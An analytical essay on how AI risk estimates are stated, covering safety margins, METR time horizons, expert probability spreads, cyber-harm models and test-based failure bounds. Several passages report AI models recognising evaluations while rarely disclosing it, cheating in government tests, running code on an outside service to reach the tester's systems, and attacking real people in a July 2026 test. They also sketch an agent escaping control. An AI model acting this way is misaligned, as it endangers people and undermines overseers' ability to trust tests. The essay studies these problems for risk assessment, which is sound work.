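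Suppose a company considers a model dangerous at 80 points on some test. It expects the test to understate the model's ability by 5 points on average, and expects later tools to add another 5. In one case in twenty, the understatement will be at least 8 points larger than average, and in one case in twenty, the gain from tools will be at least 6 points larger than expected. Adding all four figures gives a margin of 24 points, so the company would act at 56. But if the two deviations are independent and follow bell curves, this is too cautious, because their combined 95% allowance is √(8² + 6²), or 10 points, rather than 14. The margin should then be 20 points, and the company should act at 60.

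Cautious figures can count the same doubt twice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies already intend to test models in ways that avoid underestimating their abilities. If the testers have given a model every advantage, a further allowance for weak testing may be unnecessary. The two teams could easily add their margins without knowing about each other's, as the analyst and the finance director did with the storm damage. If a company published the danger level, the expected score and the action level separately, readers could see the overlap.

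Some companies also use more than one definition of the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, and the company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, which it notes may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers need to know which definition a margin is based on to interpret it.

### Why AI has no reasonable worst case in Britain

The UK government has chosen not to write a reasonable worst case for AI as such. It divides risks into acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks, and chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. It counts the evolving impact of AI as chronic, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and assesses it by a separate method. AI therefore has no position of its own on the national risk register's chart of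 likelihood and impact.

Leaving out a reasonable worst case suits the slow effects of AI, such as lost jobs or weaker trust in news. A reasonable worst case describes an event with a beginning and an end, and these effects have no clear start date. Leaving it out does not suit sudden disasters, such as an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, which would be as acute as any other attack on the grid.

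The government partly covers this gap through the acute entries. Departments must show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to and worsen the events they are responsible for. The government notes, for example, that AI can automate and speed up cyberattacks, and it monitors how new capabilities affect the register. The 2026 edition also added entries on digital failure and on disruption to data infrastructure. Forecasters also expect trouble in these areas. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked where a major AI-driven event would come from, respondents most often named cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

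The cause of a power cut hardly matters to a hospital planning for one, but a minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know how much of the risk comes from AI. AI's contribution is spread across many entries and combined with other causes, so the chart doesn't show, for example, how much of the cyber risk is due to AI. An event that fits no existing entry, such as a model copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control, may have no acute scenario.

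### Two time horizons that look like quantiles

METR's time horizons are among the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, and their percentages are easy to misread. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

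Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With the kind of curve METR uses, its chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes is 1/(1 + t/60).

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The 80% describes how reliably the AI model completes tasks, not how sure METR is of the 15 minutes. Even if METR knew the 80% and 50% horizons exactly, neither would have to change. A reader used to VaR might still mistake the 80% horizon for the cautious figure and the 50% horizon for the central estimate.

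The 80% horizon is the more cautious choice for a manager who wants to hand work to the model and can't check all of it, but it understates the risk of misuse. A criminal may not mind if the model fails four times in five at a four-hour hacking task. In ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, so retries help less than this. A safety assessor should still pay more attention to the 20% horizon of four hours than to the 80% horizon of fifteen minutes.

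METR reports the uncertainty separately, as a confidence interval around each horizon. In February 2026, using a task set introduced the month before, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. For a safety assessor, the cautious figure beside the central estimate of 14.5 hours was 98 hours, at a tail level of 97.5%. Even the 98-hour figure depends on the assumption that METR's tasks resemble the work the assessor is concerned about. Hacking a defended network may be harder or easier than a tidy software task of the same length.

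## Which conventions could be used for AI risk

A convention that works for banks or bridges may fail for AI. The argument for borrowing one has four premises:

1. Readers often mistake a deliberately cautious figure for a prediction.
2. They make this mistake less often if the figure has a clear label and a central estimate beside it.
3. Assessors can express the risks from AI in figures of this kind.
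4. The benefit of publishing such figures exceeds the cost.

The swine flu headlines and the experiments with weather forecasts are good evidence for the first premise. The weather experiments also give some support to the second, but their participants read forecasts of the next day's temperature, and a figure for a danger nobody has experienced may be harder to interpret.

The third premise needs the most scrutiny because "AI risk" covers very different things. Criminals already use AI in attacks, which investigators can sometimes count and estimate the cost of, but an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has never happened.

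### Quantiles of a probability

Value-at-risk is a quantile of the amount of money a bank loses. A single catastrophe has no such range of values, because it either happens or doesn't. If we count it as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, and its probability is 2%, the 95% quantile is 0 and the 99% quantile is 1. Neither gives any information beyond the 2%. A "95% quantile" of the chance of catastrophe must therefore describe uncertainty about the probability itself.

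Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is 9.6%. The 40% would be a poor choice for the cautious figure beside them, because it isn't a quantile of anyone's belief. It is one expert's best guess, which might move to 20% or 60% after another year of research, and the other four think it is far too high.

The highest answer isn't a reliable quantile of expert opinion either. If the five experts were a random sample from a large profession, the chance that at least one of them is above the profession's 95% quantile would be only 23% (1 − 0.95^5). The highest answer also tends to rise as the panel grows, while an estimate of the 95% quantile would approach a fixed value.

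If all five answers are equally credible, an expected-harm calculation needs their mean, as with the ten experts in the previous section. The answers can be pictured as five urns of 1,000 balls each, containing 1, 10, 20, 50 and 400 red balls. Someone who picks an urn at random and then draws one ball has a 481 in 5,000 chance of drawing red, or 9.6%. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 9.6 units, and a precaution that costs 5 units and is certain to prevent the catastrophe is worth taking. A government that used the median would put the expected harm at 2 units and refuse the precaution. One that used the highest answer would be willing to pay up to 40 units, about four times the expected harm.

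The mean is weak because 83% of it comes from one expert. Without that expert's answer, it falls from 9.6% to 2.0%. Before relying on the 9.6%, a government should find out why this expert disagrees so strongly. It can find out only if the publisher prints the individual answers.

The spread of answers also shows how much further research might be worth. Suppose research could reveal which expert is right before the government decides. The government would skip the precaution if the chance turned out to be 0.1%, 1% or 2%, buy it at 40%, and break even at 5%. Its average cost would be (0.1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5)/5, or 2.6 units, compared with 5 units if it buys the precaution now. The research is therefore worth up to 2.4 units. It would be worth nothing if all five experts had said 9.6%, even though the mean would be the same.

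A quantile of a probability does make sense when a rule limits the probability. A nuclear regulator might demand 95% confidence that a type of reactor has less than a stated chance of a meltdown each year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends a ladder of methods that Paté-Cornell devised in 1996. The lowest rung identifies only the worst case. The highest presents a family of curves that show the probability of each level of harm and the assessor's confidence in those probabilities.

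An assessor using the highest level might write, "We are 90% confident that the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack killing more than 1,000 people is below 1 in 500." A statement like this about a reactor could gradually be checked against a frequency as data came in from many similar reactors. A one-off catastrophe has no such frequency, so the 90% can only describe how far the assessor thinks better evidence might move the estimate. For such an event, it is clearer to publish the mean and the spread of answers without singling out a "cautious probability".

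### Models that estimate harm as a quantity

Researchers have started to build models that estimate harm in dollars, a measure that has quantiles in the ordinary sense. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine such models, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For example, 200 attackers making 50 attempts each, with a 2% success rate and $100,000 of damage per success, would do $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised every factor by 20%, the damage would roughly double, to $41 million.

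Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each factor for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and language models playing the part of experts did the same for the other eight kinds of attack. A simulation then combined the estimates. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the comparisons between risks could help people set priorities.

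A reader used to VaR could easily misread the results, because the published distributions describe uncertainty about the expected yearly harm. Suppose everyone knew that an attack causing $10 billion of harm had a 10% chance of happening each year and that nothing else could go wrong. The expected harm would be $1 billion a year with no uncertainty, so its 95% quantile would also be $1 billion. But the 95% quantile of harm in any one year would be $10 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate by intuition.

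The simulation also depends on how the factors move together. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and observe that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If the four factors are lognormal, each with the same spread as the storm damage, the 95% quantile of the harm is about 14 times the median when they are independent and about 193 times when they always rise and fall together.

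If the four factors are perfectly linked, multiplying their 95% quantiles gives the 95% quantile of the product, so the caution does not compound. The factors are presumably somewhere between independent and perfectly linked, but a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs, and nobody has the data to estimate every link. An assessor could at least publish the result under both extremes.

Even a correct quantile covers only the scenarios in the model. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because nobody can list every way that AI might cause harm. If the modelled scenarios account for a quarter of the expected harm, a 95% quantile three times their mean is still below the mean for all scenarios. The label should therefore name the scenarios covered, as in "95% quantile of losses from these nine kinds of attack" rather than "95% quantile of AI cyber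 losses".

### Backtesting frequent incidents

A quantile that outsiders can backtest, like a bank's VaR, suits AI incidents that are frequent and countable. For example, a company could publish a weekly count of the times its AI agents delete files without permission, along with a 95% quantile that the count should exceed in two or three weeks a year.

The count depends on what share of incidents the monitor detects. When Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, counted AI models' attempts to cheat in its tests, it warned that its monitor may have missed some and called the results lower bounds. A better monitor can make a backtest fail even if the agents have not changed. Suppose agents cause 20 independent incidents a week on average and the monitor detects half of them. The detected count averages 10, and its 95% quantile is 15. If a new monitor detects 80%,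 the average rises to 16 and the count exceeds 15 in more than half of all weeks. The company should therefore publish the monitor's estimated detection rate and revise the quantile whenever that rate changes.

Growth in use has a similar effect, so a rate per million sessions is better than a raw count. Incidents will probably cluster too, because one update can change the behaviour of every copy of a model. Like a count of VaR exceedances, a count of incidents doesn't measure severity. In one of the institute's tests, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. In a simple tally, that would count the same as a trivial cheat.

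Backtesting is harder for harm in the outside world. Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely in their estimates of damage and that common databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, researchers will find it harder to tell how much damage the same attacks would have done without AI.

None of this can validate a figure for catastrophes. Nobody can show that a model of catastrophes is accurate until they occur, and the model is meant to help prevent them. Assessors can test parts of the model, such as an estimate of how often AI-written phishing emails succeed. Those tests would improve the inputs, but the banks' record shows that a model can pass its tests in ordinary years and still be badly wrong in a crisis.

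### Tolerance bounds on test results

Companies and government institutes test AI models far more often than engineers could test an aircraft wing, and a tolerance bound is a natural way to report the results. If a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Aircraft engineers get their figure of 299 specimens from the same formula. With one failure in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

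If an AI system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. A rate that high would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. The trials must also resemble real use. Testing 300 versions of one prompt shows little about other prompts, just as testing 300 specimens cut from a single sheet of metal shows little about other sheets.

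Unlike a metal sample, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, British government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the unrecognised tests then provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

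| Share of 300 tests that the model recognises | Informative tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.0% |
| Half | 150 | 2.0% |
| 80% | 60 | 4.9% |
| 95% | 15 | 18% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

Testers could discard the tests that a model recognised as tests if they could identify them. They can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning text that the model writes as it works, but this is little help if the model seldom mentions its suspicions. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), several of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehaviour are weakening. If this continues, testers will find it harder to tell which row of the table applies to them.

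Another way is to look inside the model, as Anthropic did during automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scored each transcript and, in 43% of them, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Some of those choices may have been harmless and others may have turned a failure into a pass, so nobody can correct the bound without such an estimate.

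A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During a British government test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software those people relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

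In the 300-trial example, a tester who did not count the single failure because the model thought it was in a simulation would lower the bound from 1.6% to 1.0%. A cautious tester should count failures in full and give less weight to passes in tests that the model may have recognised. The published statement should include the assumption, as in "fewer than 1% of uses, with 95% confidence, if the model behaves in use as it does in tests."

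### Design values without an agreed target

The standard safety factors for buildings are based on a stated target, a 7 in 100,000 chance of failure over fifty years. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a similar "risk threshold" for AI, a maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. It cites American aviation guidance, which limits failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely to one in a billion flight-hours. It also cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

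For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one survey found that these limits range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. AI has no agreed limit. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk by severity (more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage), but Jackson and colleagues mention no probability in their account of it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) quotes the complaint that machine learning research has no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk.

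Koessler and colleagues would work backwards from a risk target to the level of ability at which a company must add safeguards. Suppose a regulator accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a new AI system leads to a biological attack with over 1,000 deaths. Assessors estimate a 10% chance that a group attempts such an attack in a given year, and a 10% chance that it gets past the system's safeguards. The system may raise the group's chance of success by at most one percentage point, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 is 1 in 10,000. The company would set its capability threshold at the test score where experts expect that increase. Its testers could then compare scores with the threshold without estimating the risk themselves, much as engineers apply a factor of 1.5 without calculating the chance of collapse.

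The intermediate estimates are the weak point. If the chance of an attempt is 50% instead of 10%, the permitted increase falls from 1 percentage point to 0.2. Structural engineers have a safeguard against such errors because the committees that set their factors could draw on long experience of buildings that stayed up. AI developers have no comparable record, and each new system may differ greatly from the last.

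Engineers can also reach very low targets by combining parts. If a plane can land with any one of three independent systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why assessors can't do this with a modern AI model. Nobody can divide the model into components with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Running three copies would help little if they all had the same flaw.

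For these reasons Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve, which seems right. Regulators could still start choosing targets now, but they would need to decide what each target covers, because the risks allowed under separate limits add up. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, but were later changed to set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

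Regulators can also build caution into the target instead of the estimate, as Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted. Dutch nuclear limits allow an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths reduces the permitted probability a hundredfold, so everyone can see how much extra weight the regulator gives to large accidents.

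### Paired estimates of dates and losses

Forecasts of dates and amounts fit the conventions best, because they have real quantiles and can eventually be checked against the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The central estimate is therefore 2030, with 2028 and 2034 as the lower and upper quartiles.

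Whether an earlier or a later date is cautious depends on the reader's plans. The cautious date is 2028 for a company whose plans depend on an unrestricted release, and 2034 or later for a safety campaigner who counts on governments to step in.

Such a forecast also needs an exact definition of the event. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because the models were already public. Someone who remembered only "a 50% chance of restrictions by 2030" might have thought the forecast had already come true.

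Readers can check the panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses for 2026 sooner than its figures for 2031. The median expert expects losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A single year can't show whether a quantile was right, but anyone could backtest many such forecasts together.

Conditional figures are harder to check. The panel's high figure for 2031 applies only if AI progress is rapid, so nobody can score it if progress is moderate. A publisher who wants a record of accuracy should also give an unconditional median and high quantile.

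### Planning scenarios for new kinds of attack

Some threats are too new for any of these methods. Murray and colleagues use the example of unskilled hackers attacking the equipment of a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, multiplying the current number of attackers by any factor still gives zero. Their model can estimate how much AI increases an existing kind of attack, but not how often a new kind will occur.

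Emergency planners can prepare a response without that number. They could start with the incident of July 2026 and imagine a more damaging version, in which an AI agent escapes a test and inserts malicious code into software that hospitals use. They could then work out who has the authority to shut the agent down, how to warn the hospitals, and how long each step would take at night.

The scenario should specify which countermeasures it assumes, which the British pandemic scenarios did inconsistently. One version could assume that the developer stops the agent within a minute, and another that copies keep running on computers the developer doesn't control. Comparing the two would show how much a reliable off switch reduces the harm. The scenario also needs a date, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, attackers and defenders adapt to each other while a written model stays the same.

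A finance ministry choosing whether to fund AI safety or flood defences would still need a probability. If assessors can offer only a rough one, they should report it as a range beside the scenario.

### False precision, lost labels and manipulation

The fourth premise, that the benefit exceeds the cost, depends on the kind of figure. A company that has already run 300 tests can publish the number of tests and the bound with almost no extra work. Estimating the harm from a kind of attack takes much more work. For the ransomware estimates alone, nine specialists answered two rounds of questions with a discussion in between. Jackson and colleagues also report that few people know enough about both AI and the relevant field.

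Critics may reply that such work produces numbers far more exact than the evidence allows. Participants in the workshop partly shared this worry, and thought that adding detail to a model could give a false sense of accuracy. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors choose a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. Bands represent the uncertainty better than decimals do, but they widen quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If an attack requires three steps, and the top of the band for each step's probability is ten times the bottom, the top of the combined band is a thousand times the bottom. Assessors also need to state how confident they are that the true value lies inside the band, because otherwise the top of the band has no tail level.

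They also recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen dangers. The buffer is sensible, but assessors should report it separately so that it doesn't become undeclared caution like that in Canada's budgets.

Murray and colleagues give a better reason for using exact numbers, which is that experts can see precisely where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may not realise that one expects ten attacks a year and the other a thousand. Exact numbers can also be useful when they are wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions. If one model gives yearly damage of $2 billion and another gives $20 billion, but faster software repairs prevent more harm than staff training in both, a security team can act on that ranking.

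No wording can fully prevent readers from repeating a figure without its label. With the five expert answers, a headline of "up to 40%" would be accurate but misleading. The publisher can reduce the risk of misleading readers by leading with "average 9.6%, but 2.0% without the highest answer" and by never calling the 40% a worst case.

Manipulation is the most serious of the three objections. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company facing a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates, and that uncertainty about the risk makes low estimates easy to defend. Banks short of capital seem to have understated VaR for a similar reason. Supervisors could check the banks' figures afterwards by counting how often losses exceeded them, but there would be no such record for checking estimates of catastrophic risk.

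The suggested remedies are checks by regulators, the use of outside assessors, and splitting a risk into steps that different people estimate. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that a group obtains the material and another the chance that it manages to release it. Nobody then knows which answer would bring the total below the limit. But small biases still multiply. If five assessors each estimate 20% too low, the combined estimate is only about a third of what it should be. A regulator would need to commission some estimates of its own to notice this.

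Using AI systems as the assessors would be cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues consider it circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. In the 2025 results, the human experts' estimates spread further into the extremes as the assumed ability of the attackers' AI increased, while the language models' estimates showed no such pattern. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, a 95% quantile based on their answers would probably be too low for the most capable systems, and readers couldn't tell from the published figure alone whether it came from models or human experts.
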